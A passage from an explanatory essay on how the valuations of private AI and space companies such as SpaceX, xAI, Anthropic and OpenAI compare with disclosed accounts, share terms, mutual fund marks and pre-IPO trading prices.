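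He had already learned most of what he needed about the two older businesses from the leaked figures. He had put 2025 revenue at $4.1 billion for launches and $11.4 billion for Starlink, and the audited figures were $4.09 billion and $11.39 billion. He expected an operating loss of $2 billion, but the actual loss was $2.6 billion. Other outsiders did less well with leaks. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog post written before the public filing, correctly put the company's total revenue at $18.7 billion but put launch revenue at about $5.5 billion, a third too high.

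Damodaran's estimate of the number of shares was within 2% of the prospectus figure, after adjusting for a stock split. He assumed 2.47 billion shares, or 12.3 billion after SpaceX split each share into five on May 4. The prospectus showed 12.5 billion.

### What the accounts showed about xAI

The largest error was in AI revenue. Damodaran had put xAI's 2025 revenue at $80 million to $100 million, while SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), reports $3.2 billion for the AI segment. He counted subscriptions to Grok, but the segment also includes X's paid subscriptions, sales of X's data, and X's advertising, which made up most of its revenue. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, the segment without X's advertising brought in 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue, which is about $1.25 billion.

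Bloomberg had reported in January 2026 that xAI's revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, closer to Damodaran's figure than to the segment's. The accounts do not show whether such estimates were right about Grok, because SpaceX combines Grok and X subscriptions when it explains the segment's growth. It does report that about 0.9 million people paid for Grok and 4.1 million for X at the end of 2025. Three months later, Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers, including those on a cheaper new plan.

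Readers who wanted to know what it costs to run an AI lab learned much more, because most of the segment's research spending goes to training Grok.

| AI segment, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,687 | 2,178 | 456 |
| Research and development | 1,176 | 5,064 | 2,379 |
| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |

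SpaceX's AI segment lost $1.99 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, compared with OpenAI's $1.60. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost $3.02 per dollar. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that the segment's revenue that quarter was about a third below what Twitter alone had earned in the quarter before Elon Musk bought it. Capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of SpaceX's total, and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Damodaran gives $9.1 billion for 2025, perhaps because he subtracted depreciation. A reader who relied on his figure would underestimate what xAI's data centres cost by over a quarter.

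Bloomberg also reported in January that xAI used $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. Morningstar puts the AI segment's negative free cash flow for the whole year at $14 billion. If the two figures cover the same activities, the last quarter accounted for about $6 billion, which is plausible given how fast capital spending was rising. The press had therefore given a fair picture of the scale of the spending four months before the prospectus.

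The accounts also need careful reading, because the end of some accounting charges hid a continuing decline in the AI segment's gross margin. The margin fell from 36% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, the decline behind Damodaran's lower forecast. The reported margin rose from 38% in the first quarter of 2025 to 44% a year later, but $89 million of the cost saving came from charges that stopped once X and xAI had finished writing off some technology. With those charges added back, the margin would have fallen to 33%.

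The most important fact about xAI's near future was in the prospectus but not in the accounts. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year, which is nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Morningstar observes that the annual payment nearly matches what SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses together earned that year. No income statement could include a full quarter of the contract until months later. Either side can cancel at ninety days' notice, so an analyst still has to guess how long the payments will last. The contract may mean that SpaceX has found a profitable second use for its data centres, or that it has more capacity than Grok's customers need.

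Even recent accounts went out of date quickly. Damodaran used the balance sheet from the end of 2025, when SpaceX held $1.9 billion more cash than debt. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that by the end of March SpaceX's cash had fallen to $15.85 billion and its debt had reached $29.1 billion. Its net position had worsened by about $15 billion in three months. That is only about 1% of the company's value, but it is more than the whole change in Damodaran's estimate of what the business was worth.

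### How the estimates compared with the market price

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. That was 36% above Damodaran's June estimate of about $1.30 trillion, or roughly $100 a share. The first trade, at $150, valued the company at about $1.96 trillion, 51% above his estimate. In April he had already expected the IPO to be priced about 50% above his valuation, so publishing the accounts did little to close the gap between him and the buyers.

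Other analysts' estimates were further from the offer price. Nicholas Owens, who covers SpaceX for the investment research firm Morningstar, valued the company at $780 billion two weeks after the prospectus appeared, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The offer price valued SpaceX at 2.3 times his estimate. Everyone involved had the same audited accounts, so they must have disagreed about what would happen next and how to value it.

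Cambridge Judge Business School's *SpaceX's $1.8 trillion IPO* (2026) puts the offer price at about 95 times 2025 revenue. OpenAI, which had published no accounts, was valued at 65 times revenue in March 2026. The businesses differ too much for the comparison to show how disclosure affects valuation, but investors will clearly pay a very high multiple even when a company has disclosed its finances. Brent Goldfarb (2026), who studies technology bubbles at the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, expects prices to follow shared expectations rather than evidence when investors are buying a milestone in 2028 instead of cash flow in 2026.

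A prospectus is partly a sales document. SpaceX estimated its total market at $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI. Damodaran thought this bordered on fantasy and used $3 trillion to $4 trillion as the potential market for AI products and services sold to businesses. His figure is still a guess, and it affects the value far more than anything in the 2025 accounts.

Valuations also depend on assumptions that the analyst never revisits. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Damodaran's model has an input for the probability that the company fails, which he left at zero in both valuations. If SpaceX had a 10% chance of failing and its shareholders then received nothing, its expected value would be about $120 billion lower, more than ten times the change he made after reading the prospectus. Zero is hard to defend for a company spending so heavily on a business with large losses.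 The right deduction is probably less than the full 10%, though, because Starlink earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025 and SpaceX would have assets left to sell if it failed.

### How much weight the two cases can bear

WeWork's target valuation fell by well over half after its prospectus, while SpaceX sold its shares at the bottom of its earlier target range. Tunguz had reported that range before the public filing as $1.75 trillion to more than $2 trillion. One analyst's estimate of SpaceX's value also showed almost no change, but it is less comparable to WeWork's target. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) disclosed a $4.9 billion annual loss and a founder who would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, and investors still accepted roughly the price that SpaceX had hoped for.

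Neumann's control had been one of the main complaints about WeWork. The same kind of disclosure can evidently frighten investors in one company but not in another, depending on what they already think of the founder and the business. SpaceX dominated rocket launches and had a profitable internet service, while WeWork had no comparable advantage over other landlords.

WeWork shows that an investor with full access can pay several times what others will, even when much of the bad news is already public. This weakens the argument that OpenAI's backers must be right because they have seen the books. WeWork can't show how often private valuations are wrong, or how much of a typical error comes from missing accounts. Famous cases also include too many disasters, because people remember a collapse like WeWork's and tend to forget companies whose prospectuses matched expectations and led to ordinary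 listings.

Damodaran's revision is a single observation, and his method limits what it can show. Almost all the value in his model comes from his assumptions about 2036, so the 2025 accounts can change his valuation only by changing those assumptions. An analyst who valued SpaceX from its current profits would have reacted much more strongly to the size of the AI losses. Damodaran also had good leaks to work from, and his April figures for launches and Starlink were nearly exact. He would have learned more from the prospectus without the leaks.

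Within those limits, the SpaceX case supports one conclusion that does not depend on Damodaran. The offer price and Morningstar's estimate differed by a factor of 2.3 after the accounts were public, so competent people can disagree widely about a company's value even with complete disclosure. Measuring how much they would have disagreed without the accounts would require data on many companies, and preferably a change in disclosure rules that the companies did not choose.

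## What the headline valuation of a private company measures

SoftBank may have misjudged WeWork, but a headline valuation can be too high even when the buyer knows everything about the company and judges it correctly, because the post-money formula applies the price of the newest shares to every share.

The formula works for most listed companies because all their shares have the same claim on the company's money. A private company usually raises money every year or two by selling a new class of preferred shares. These normally carry a liquidation preference, which gives the buyers the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or fails. Holders can also convert preferred shares into ordinary ones, and will do so whenever that pays more.

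### An example with two classes of shares

The company in the earlier example sold 10 million new shares at $10 and had 90 million others, so its post-money valuation was $1 billion. Suppose only the new shares carry a liquidation preference, and the owners will soon sell the company for either $1.4 billion or $60 million, with equal probability. This example ignores interest.

At $1.4 billion, the new shareholders gain by converting, and every share receives $14. At $60 million, they ask for their money back instead. The company owes them $100 million, so they take the whole $60 million, or $6 a share, and the older shares get nothing.

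| | New shares | Older shares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 10 million | 90 million |
| Payment per share in a $1.4 billion sale | $14 | $14 |
| Payment per share in a $60 million sale | $6 | $0 |
| Value per share (average of the two) | $10 | $7 |
| Value of the whole class | $100 million | $630 million |
| Value of the class in the headline figure | $100 million | $900 million |

The two classes together are worth $730 million, which is also the average of the two sale prices. The headline figure of $1 billion therefore overstates the company's value by 37%. The buyers paid what their shares were worth, and publishing the company's accounts would not change any number in the table. An outsider would need the terms of the new shares to correct the headline figure.

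The gap shrinks as the bad sale becomes less likely. If the chance of a bad sale is 10%, the good sale must pay about $10.44 a share for a new share to be worth $10. The older shares are then worth $9.40 each and the company $946 million, so the headline overstates the company's value by only 6%.

Real contracts can be more generous to the newest investors. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold $150 million of shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion. It promised the buyers their money back first in a sale, and at least $18.56 worth of ordinary shares for each of their shares if it listed. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) models the value of each class of shares separately, and estimates that the whole of Square was worth $2.2 billion and an ordinary share $5.62. Square's staff held many options to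 buy shares at $9.11. An employee who subtracted that from $15.46 would have valued each option at more than $6, but the model's estimate is $2.85.

Square went public at $9 a share in November 2015, and the 2014 buyers received $93 million of extra shares under their guarantee. The IPO price was 1.6 times the model's value for an ordinary share, and the headline price was 1.7 times the IPO price. The model's value was only slightly closer to the IPO price than the headline price was, though Square's value may have changed in the 13 months between the 2014 purchase and the IPO.

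Generous terms for new investors can also raise a headline valuation while the company loses value. SpaceX sold shares at $3.88 in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after its third failed test flight. The price was up from $3.00 in March 2007, and the headline valuation rose by 36%. But SpaceX had promised the new investors twice their money back, ahead of everyone else, if the company was sold. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its true value had fallen by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulating its valuation, since investors may have demanded such terms in a bad year.

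### How Gornall and Strebulaev measured the gap

The two researchers began with more than 400 highly valued companies. They kept US companies founded after 1994 that had raised venture capital at a headline valuation above $1 billion between 2005 and January 2017. After they dropped 12 companies whose filings lacked the necessary terms, 135 remained, with an average of eight share classes each.

The terms came from each company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, which a company files with its home state and must refile whenever it changes the rights of its shares. Three lawyers and three law students turned the charters into data, and both researchers also read them. Anyone can obtain a charter, so outsiders can often learn a company's share terms while its accounts are still secret. But the wording varies a lot, and commercial databases miss some of the most valuable rights. A charter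 can also leave out a key number, as when Stripe, another payments company, defined the price of one class of shares by referring to a separate agreement.

The model then runs option pricing in reverse. A preferred share resembles an ordinary share with an option attached, because its holder can choose between two payouts. An option trader normally starts from the value of a company and works out the value of the option. Here the price of the new shares is known, so the researchers look for the company value that would make that price fair. In the simplest case, investors put in an amount $I$ at a headline valuation $P$, and the company is later sold for $X$. The investors receive

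$$f(X)=\max\left\{\frac{I}{P}\,X,\;\min\{I,X\}\right\}.$$

The first term is their share of the sale price if they convert, and the second is their money back, or as much of it as the sale price covers. With $I$ at $100 million and $P$ at $1 billion, the formula gives the $140 million and $60 million in the example above. If the company goes public instead, most charters require preferred shares to convert, so the payout is only the first term.

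The model replaces the two sale prices with a whole range. The company's value drifts randomly with a volatility of 90% a year, and the company is sold, listed or closed after four years on average. The researchers compute what each class would receive under its contract in every case, and find today's company value $X_0$ that solves

$$I = E\left[e^{-rT} f(X_T)\right],$$

where $T$ is the time until the exit and $r$ is the risk-free interest rate, which they set at 2.5%. The average assumes that the company's value grows at the risk-free rate. This is a standard device in option pricing that makes it unnecessary to estimate the extra return investors want for bearing risk.

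The effect of each term is easiest to see in a hypothetical company that has already raised $50 million and now raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion.

| Terms of the newest shares | Model value of the company | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Money back once, ranking equally with older preferred shares | $771 million | 30% |
| Money back before all other shareholders | $736 million | 36% |
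| Money back twice | $514 million | 94% |
| Extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid | $639 million | 56% |
| Right to refuse conversion in an IPO below what they paid | $646 million | 55% |
| As in the first row, but the round raises $400 million | $874 million | 14% |

The 30% overstatement in the first row comes partly from the preference and partly from shares set aside for staff options that the company has not yet granted. Headline valuations usually count these shares, although nobody owns them. The model sets them at 5% of the total. Without them, the overstatement falls to 23%.

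Gornall and Strebulaev report that headline valuations of the 135 real companies were on average 48% above their model's values. The median overstatement was 37%, and the range ran from 5% to 187%. Fourteen companies were overstated by more than 100%, and 65 were worth less than $1 billion by the model's values. Ordinary shares were overstated by 56% on average.

The average overstatement gives each company equal weight, but the largest companies had smaller gaps. The average headline valuation was $4.1 billion and the average model value was $3.2 billion, so the overstatement weighted by dollars was about 28%. The overstatement averaged 23% for the ten most valuable companies that were still private. An earlier draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), lists overstatements of 12% for Uber at $68 billion, 18% for WeWork at $18 billion and 59% for SpaceX at $10.5 billion in 2015. The 18% overstatement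 from WeWork's share terms would explain only a small part of the fall in its valuation in 2019.

Headline valuations were more overstated at companies that later did badly. Of the 51 companies that had been sold, listed or closed by February 2018, the worst-performing fifth had an average overstatement of 113%, against 43% for the best-performing fifth. A struggling company may offer investors generous terms to avoid a visible cut in its share price. The sample is small, but it suggests that headline valuations are least reliable for struggling companies.

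### Objections to the 48% figure

Preferences usually end at an IPO, because the preferred shares convert to common stock, and most successful companies eventually list. The model partly allows for this by giving a company worth $1 billion at exit a 65% chance of listing rather than selling itself, and a higher chance if it is worth more. When Gornall and Strebulaev assume instead that exits are almost always IPOs, which they consider unrealistic, the median overstatement falls from 37% to 23%. Part of the remaining overstatement comes from ungranted options, which an IPO doesn't turn into value.

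The objection is much stronger for a company near a trillion dollars. The model assumes that any company worth more than $100 billion at exit will go public. That assumption is reasonable, since few buyers could pay several hundred billion dollars. The largest takeover the researchers cite is Vodafone's $172 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 1999. For a lab with a headline valuation of $1 trillion, an ordinary preference would therefore matter only if the lab lost at least 90% of its value and then sold itself.

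But a single clause can reverse this conclusion. If Uber's newest investors had been able to block an IPO below the price they had paid, Uber's overstatement would have been 52% instead of 12%. The same clause would have raised the average overstatement for the ten most valuable private companies from 23% to 74%. Investors in 24% of the 135 companies could veto IPOs at low prices. An outsider who assumes that a large company's terms are ordinary will usually be right, but will badly misjudge the company's value if its terms are unusual.

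Failure may also be less likely than the model assumes. At a volatility of 90%, the company loses 85% of its value in five years on the model's typical path, which seems far too pessimistic for a large company with fast-growing revenue. Yet cutting the volatility to 50% lowers the median overstatement only to 35%. When losses are smaller, investors need the preference less, but the company also has more money left to pay it. The researchers did not test a lower volatility, although NASDAQ companies worth more than $1 billion had a volatility of only 32% from 2011 to 2016. That is probably too low for an AI lab, judging by how sharply Anthropic's shares moved in their first weeks of trading.

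The median falls to 27% if investors never use their power to hold up an IPO, to 28% if a quarter of companies later strip investors of their preferences in a rescue round, and to 25% if debt equals a tenth of the company's value.

A more basic limit is that the model assumes the new shares were priced correctly. It would accept SoftBank's price for WeWork and adjust only for the terms of the shares. The 48% therefore leaves out any mistake the buyers made about the business.

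### How mutual funds value the same shares

Most owners of private shares never publish what they think the shares are worth. Amazon and Alphabet report gains on their Anthropic stakes, but mutual funds go further and list a value for each holding. If a company is unlisted, the fund has to estimate the value itself, and this estimate is called a fair-value mark. Investors buy and sell the fund's shares every day at a price based on the values of its holdings, so a wrong mark moves money from some investors to others.

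Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) studied these marks in *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*. Their data cover 334 share classes in 199 companies, held by 235 funds from 43 fund families between 2010 and 2018. A fund family is a group of funds under one manager, such as Fidelity. The researchers took the marks from the funds' quarterly SEC filings and identified the exact share class each fund held, so the terms of the shares could not explain why two funds reported different values for the same class on the same date.

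In April 2014, for example, funds run by Morgan Stanley, Fidelity and Thrivent bought the same class of Airbnb shares at $40.71. All three still valued the shares at that price in June. By December, Morgan Stanley's fund had raised its valuation to $50.41, while the other two had not changed theirs. All three raised their valuations sharply in mid-2015, after Airbnb announced a new round, and then diverged again. In September 2016, when another round set a new price, all three valued the shares at $105.

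The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the marks divided by their average. Marks of $19 and $22 would give 10.3%. Disagreement averaged 9.6% between fund families and exceeded 24.8% in a tenth of cases. It averaged only 0.1% between funds of the same family, probably because one committee sets the value for all of them.

Funds also left their marks unchanged for long periods. In 46% of quarters, a fund family reported no change in the value of a private holding, compared with 0.4% for listed shares. Families took 2.3 quarters on average to move a mark from the price they had first paid. In the year before a new round, about nine marks in ten were below the price of that round, typically by about a third. Some of that gap came from growth that no fund could have foreseen, and some came from funds being slow to update their marks. In the ten days after a new round,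 funds that held the company's shares earned about 0.4% more than expected, as they adjusted their marks to the new price.

Funds tend to value private companies at or near the last price paid. At the end of the quarter in which a new round took place, they valued 86% of the newly issued holdings at exactly the deal price, and most of the rest at 10% less. The average disagreement of 9.6% among funds understates the uncertainty, because many funds copied the same number.

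Some of the disagreement comes from unequal information. Fund families with large private holdings or better access to the companies changed their marks more often when there was no public news, and their marks followed those of other families less closely. Agarwal and colleagues note that large investors often negotiate rights to regular reports from the company. The published study found no support for two other explanations, fear of lawsuits and deliberate smoothing of fund results.

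A fund that values its older shares at the newest price also repeats the error in the headline valuation. In *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) used an option model to value the older share classes that funds held when a company issued a new one. Under the model, the newest shares were worth 48% more than the older ones, but funds valued the two almost equally, which put the older shares 43% above their modeled value. When a fund held two classes and gave them the same price, the two marks implied total company values that differed by 37%.

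This study also tested the defence that fund managers expect an IPO, after which all share classes are worth the same. Within five years, 45% of the companies that mutual funds had invested in had listed, compared with 14% for a group of venture investments, but about 40% of the funds' companies were still private. The valuation gap was smaller in the year before an IPO and after a round at a lower price, so funds seem to correct part of the error when events prompt them to reconsider their valuations. The two research teams' similar results do not independently confirm the size of the overstatement, because both models assume a volatility of 90% and treat the newest price as fair.

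### Funds' marks of Anthropic in autumn 2026

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it possible to check the values funds had assigned to its shares weeks earlier against a market price. Shannon (2026) collected those values for Morningstar in *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn’t Worth It*. All figures below adjust for a ten-for-one share split. The May funding round had priced the shares at $58.90.

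| Fund or fund company | Date of mark | Mark per share | IPO price of $83 compared with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearBridge Select | September 30 | $58.90 | 41% above |
| Fidelity | last disclosure before November 9 | about $82 | 1% above |
| Tema Electrification | September 30 | $85.10 | 2% below |
| T. Rowe Price | October 30 | $91.65 | 9% below |

ClearBridge's and Tema's marks for the same day are 44% apart. By the measure Agarwal and colleagues used, the gap is 26%, which would have been in the top tenth of cases from 2010 to 2018. But these two funds had the most extreme marks on that date, so comparing them exaggerates how much funds disagreed in general.

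On September 30, ClearBridge was still using the May price, although Anthropic had grown quickly since then. Multiplying its mark by the number of shares gave a valuation of about $965 billion, while other funds' marks implied $1.4 trillion. The gap of more than $400 billion came mainly from the age of ClearBridge's price. The terms of the shares contributed little, because Anthropic was close to an IPO, in which nearly all classes normally convert. Shannon thinks ClearBridge may have revised its mark after the prospectus came out.

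Fidelity had unusually good access to Anthropic. It bought its first shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in March 2024, was the only asset manager in the March 2025 round, and has joined every round since (Welch 2026, *How Fidelity Built Its Anthropic Bet*). Its mark was almost exactly the IPO price, which fits the finding that better-informed fund families keep their marks more current.

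A company's headline valuation depends on its number of shares as well as their price, so two valuations can differ by $150 billion while the share price is nearly the same. Welch compares Fidelity's valuation of Anthropic, about $1.35 trillion, with the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was seeking. The difference looks like a possible gain of 11%, but it was about 1% per share, because the $1.35 trillion uses the number of shares from May and Anthropic had more shares by the time it listed.

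Tema's mark was within 3% of the IPO price almost four weeks before Anthropic published its accounts. Tema may have relied on press reports of the expected valuation or on quotes from platforms that trade unlisted shares. The mark shows that a fund could anticipate the market's opening estimate without a public prospectus. Being close to the IPO price doesn't prove that the mark was right, since the market price swung widely over the next two weeks.

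### Contract terms compared with missing accounts

For a typical company in the sample of 135, the error from share terms is about as large as the error from not knowing present finances in the earlier example. An overstatement of 37% means that the company is worth 27% less than its headline valuation. In the version of the example where growth was the larger uncertainty, a typical unfavourable surprise about present finances was 26%. But share terms always make the headline too high, so an outsider can reduce that error by marking every headline down.

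The headline valuation of a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic probably has a smaller error of this kind, because such a company is more likely to go public than to be sold. The best available guide is the range of overstatement from Uber's 12% to the 23% average for the ten most valuable private companies. That range would put OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, between $1.02 trillion and $1.12 trillion. This estimate is rough, since the companies in the sample were much smaller and the articles about OpenAI's leaked accounts did not include the terms of its newest shares. If OpenAI's investors could block an IPO at a low price, an overstatement of 52%, as in the Uber calculation, would put the company at about $820 billion.

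Publishing accounts changed estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4% on prediction markets and Damodaran's valuation of SpaceX by 1% to 11%. Both changes were smaller than the distortion that share terms can cause, though leaks had already revealed some of the information. For a well-reported lab, share terms may therefore distort the headline valuation as much as missing accounts do, or somewhat more. Both effects are small compared with the disagreement over SpaceX's value among people who had read the same accounts.

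## Trading shares of private companies before they list

Mutual funds estimate the value of their private shares, often by copying the price of the last funding round. People who trade such shares might value them more accurately, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading on it. In 2026 people traded SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI in several kinds of market before any of the three had published accounts. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed, so their first public prices show how far off the earlier ones were.

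### What a buyer gets

The most direct way to buy shares is in a sale the company runs itself, usually a tender offer. The company, or an investor it has chosen, offers to buy employees' shares at a fixed price. The buyer gets the shares themselves and often sees some of the company's figures. But the company agrees to the price beforehand, so a tender offer reveals little about the company's value beyond what a funding round already shows.

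Platforms such as Forge and Hiive match existing shareholders with outside buyers, who must be accredited investors. The company can still veto share transfers, and according to Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO*, the platform arranges no trade without the company's explicit approval. Forge calculates a daily indicative price for about 200 private companies, but in the autumn of 2026 it had none for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a buyer needed at least $25 million for Anthropic shares and closer to $1 million for OpenAI shares.

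Small investors can invest in private companies through closed-end funds that hold those companies' shares and trade on an exchange. Unlike an ordinary mutual fund, a closed-end fund doesn't have to buy back its shares at the value of its holdings, so its share price can drift far from that value.

Crypto companies also sell tokens that are supposed to follow the price of a private share. One seller, PreStocks, says special-purpose vehicles (companies set up only to hold an investment) back its tokens. According to Block Scholes' *How On-Chain Markets Have Priced Recent IPOs* (2026), the vehicles may hold the shares only indirectly, and buyers often can't find out who the counterparties are. On May 12, 2026, Anthropic declared unauthorised transfers of its shares void, including those through tokens and special-purpose vehicles. PreStocks tokens fell 40–50% within a week, according to Datawallet's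 *How to Trade Tokenized Anthropic Futures (Pre-IPO)*. Anthropic's valuation rose sharply in a funding round sixteen days after the declaration, so the tokens fell because buyers doubted that they owned anything, not because the business had worsened.

A perpetual future is a cash-settled bet on a price, with no expiry date. Its holder owns no shares and has no vote. Crypto exchanges such as Binance and Hyperliquid offer these contracts on unlisted companies, and traders can bet on a fall as easily as on a rise. The offer in Kraken's *Trade Anthropic and Open AI at up to 5x leverage* excludes customers in the United States, the European Economic Area, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

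An exchange normally keeps a perpetual future close to the share price by charging one side. For example, buyers pay sellers while the future is above the share price. An unlisted company has no share price, so Trade.xyz, which runs contracts on Hyperliquid, compares the future with a lagged version of its own price and cuts the payment to a hundredth of the usual rate. Until the company lists, nothing outside the contract pulls its price towards the company's value. If the company misses the contract's listing deadline, traders settle at the contract's own recent average price, according to Arrakis Finance's *How Six Venues Priced the SpaceX IPO Before Nasdaq Did*. A trader who valued the company correctly would then lose money if other traders had moved the price the other way.

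Some contracts avoid this circularity by adding outside data, but errors in that data can distort their prices. On May 28 a data feed recorded SpaceX's five-for-one share split as a price collapse, and one contract fell 45% in under half an hour, according to DefiLlama's *The rise of HIP-3 pre-IPO markets, and how to price them*. The exchange forcibly closed the positions of about 400 traders before the price recovered.

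Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%. *SpaceX Pre-IPO Perps Trade Above IPO Price on Hyperliquid* (Castro, 2026) reported that Polymarket traders gave SpaceX about a 74% chance of ending its first day above $2 trillion. It did, but one outcome can't show whether 74% was the right probability. Other contracts are hard to interpret as valuations. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Polymarket prices implied a 74.5% chance that it would be worth more than Bitcoin this year (Fatima, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), but that probability also depends on the price of Bitcoin.

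### Why these prices can be wrong

Private shares rarely trade. Smalera warns that quotes for them may rest on limited trading and don't show what a buyer could actually pay. Augment adds that prices jump after a funding round, a tender offer, a large sale or a headline instead of moving smoothly.

Layers of ownership distort the quotes further. A buyer may own part of an investment vehicle that owns part of a second vehicle, which holds the shares. If each vehicle charges a 5% upfront fee, for example, $100 buys $90.25 of shares, and both vehicles may later take a cut of any gain. Two quotes can therefore differ by about 10% even if the buyers agree on what the company is worth.

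Sellers also tend to know more than buyers, a problem that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose a share is worth $80 or $120 with equal probability, and only employees know which. Half of them need cash and will sell either way. The rest sell only if the share is worth $80. Twice as many employees then sell when the share is worth $80 as when it is worth $120, so the average share on offer is worth $93.33, not $100. If published accounts narrowed the possible values to $95 and $105, the average would be $98.33. Missing accounts lower the price in this example by about 5%.

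A lack of short selling (borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) has the opposite effect and raises the price. Edward Miller, a finance scholar, argued in 1977 that without short selling, the most optimistic investors set the price. Suppose investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly from $50 to $150, and there are only enough shares for a fifth of them. The most optimistic fifth buy, and the price is $130, although the average estimate is $100. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which of the two effects is larger.

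### Destiny Tech100

Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund that holds shares of private technology companies, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in March 2024. Within two weeks it traded above $100 a share, while its last published net asset value (its holdings minus its debts, per share) was $4.84. Small investors had few other ways to buy SpaceX or OpenAI, and the fund had few shares for sale. Secrecy about the companies' accounts can't explain a price 20 times the net asset value, because the same companies had recently sold shares to investors at prices close to the fund's valuations.

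| Date | Share price | Latest net asset value per share | Price compared with net asset value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | above $100 | $4.84 | about 20 times |
| April 28, 2026 | $29.19 | $19.97 (end of 2025) | 46% premium |
| November 19, 2026 | $24.26 | $38.32 (September 30, 2026) | 37% discount |

The premium did not shrink steadily. Stock Analysis' *Destiny Tech100 Inc. (DXYZ)* lists a share price high of $72.87 in the past year, nearly twice even the September net asset value.

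Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported that its net asset value per share rose from $6.44 at the end of 2024 to $19.97 a year later. Part of that rise probably came from the fund selling its own shares for more than their net asset value. In the last quarter of 2025, the fund's portfolio grew 2.8-fold, from $153.3 million in September to $434.0 million, but net asset value per share rose only 76%, so the number of shares must have grown by about 60%. For example, if a fund with 10 shares and $200 of holdings sells 10 more shares at $40 each, it has $600 and 20 shares. Its net asset value rises from $20 to $30 a share, although its companies are worth no more than before.

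The November discount, like the earlier premium, is hard to blame on missing accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) warns that the size of the discount depends on how accurate the fund's private valuations are. But it also quotes an investor who put the fund's holdings at 40% cash, 21% Anthropic, 13% OpenAI and 8% SpaceX. If that is right, the cash, SpaceX (already listed) and Anthropic (which began trading that day) were worth $26.44 a share, more than the fund's price, so buyers were paying nothing for OpenAI and some 30 other companies.

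Investors may have been allowing for Destiny Tech100's fees and for limits on when it could sell its holdings. They also no longer needed the fund in order to own SpaceX or Anthropic. Just before Anthropic's first trade, Destiny Tech100 was down 4.8% and the similar Fundrise Innovation Fund was down 8.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). Destiny Tech100's price seems to have reflected demand for access to private companies at least as much as the value of those companies.

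### Quotes for SpaceX and Anthropic before their prospectuses

Few usable price quotes are available from before the two prospectuses appeared, on May 20 for SpaceX and October 26 for Anthropic. For SpaceX, jpstock-reports' *Pre-IPO Stocks DD* (2026), a machine-written digest, listed a price of $616–621 on May 6, or about $124 after adjusting for the share split. The Trade.xyz future opened on May 17 and soon settled near $203, according to Unchained.

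BitMEX's *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* reports that June bids for Anthropic shares on Forge and Hiive implied a valuation of about $1.05 trillion, while asking prices implied $1.15 trillion. Yellow's *Is The Anthropic Perp Sell-Off A Warning For Pre-IPO Crypto Bets?* reports that a future on the crypto exchange Coinbase opened at $1.73 trillion on June 22. DefiLlama lists two prices for late August, one for private shares and one averaged over futures on 18 exchanges.

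| Quote | Implied value | Compared with IPO price | Compared with first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 6, mixed private-share and crypto price | $1.62 trillion | 8% below | 23% below |
| SpaceX, May 17, Trade.xyz future | $2.66 trillion | 50% above | 26% above |
| Anthropic, June, midpoint on brokered platforms | $1.10 trillion | 27% below | 37% below |
| Anthropic, June 22, Coinbase future | $1.73 trillion | 15% above | 1% below |
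| Anthropic, late August, private shares | $1.38 trillion | 8% below | 21% below |
| Anthropic, late August, average of futures | $1.96 trillion | 31% above | 12% above |

The SpaceX values use the 13.08 billion shares outstanding after the IPO. Including options would raise every SpaceX value by the same proportion, so the percentages would not change. SpaceX closed its first day at $160.95 a share (Michigan Public, 2026), or $2.1 trillion. Anthropic's values are fully diluted, at about $1.5 trillion for the IPO and $1.75 trillion for the first close. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses a smaller share count for the same closing price, which would make the August futures look 51% too high instead of 12%.

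In every case, quotes for private shares were too low and futures were above the IPO price. In late August, Anthropic futures were 42% above the private shares. A trader who bought the shares and shorted the futures would have profited when the two prices converged at the listing, but few people had the $25 million and Anthropic's consent that the trade required. Neither group had the company's financial accounts, so missing accounts can't explain why their prices differed so much. The private sellers may have known more, but that alone would not have kept the futures so far above their price.

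#### What moved the quotes

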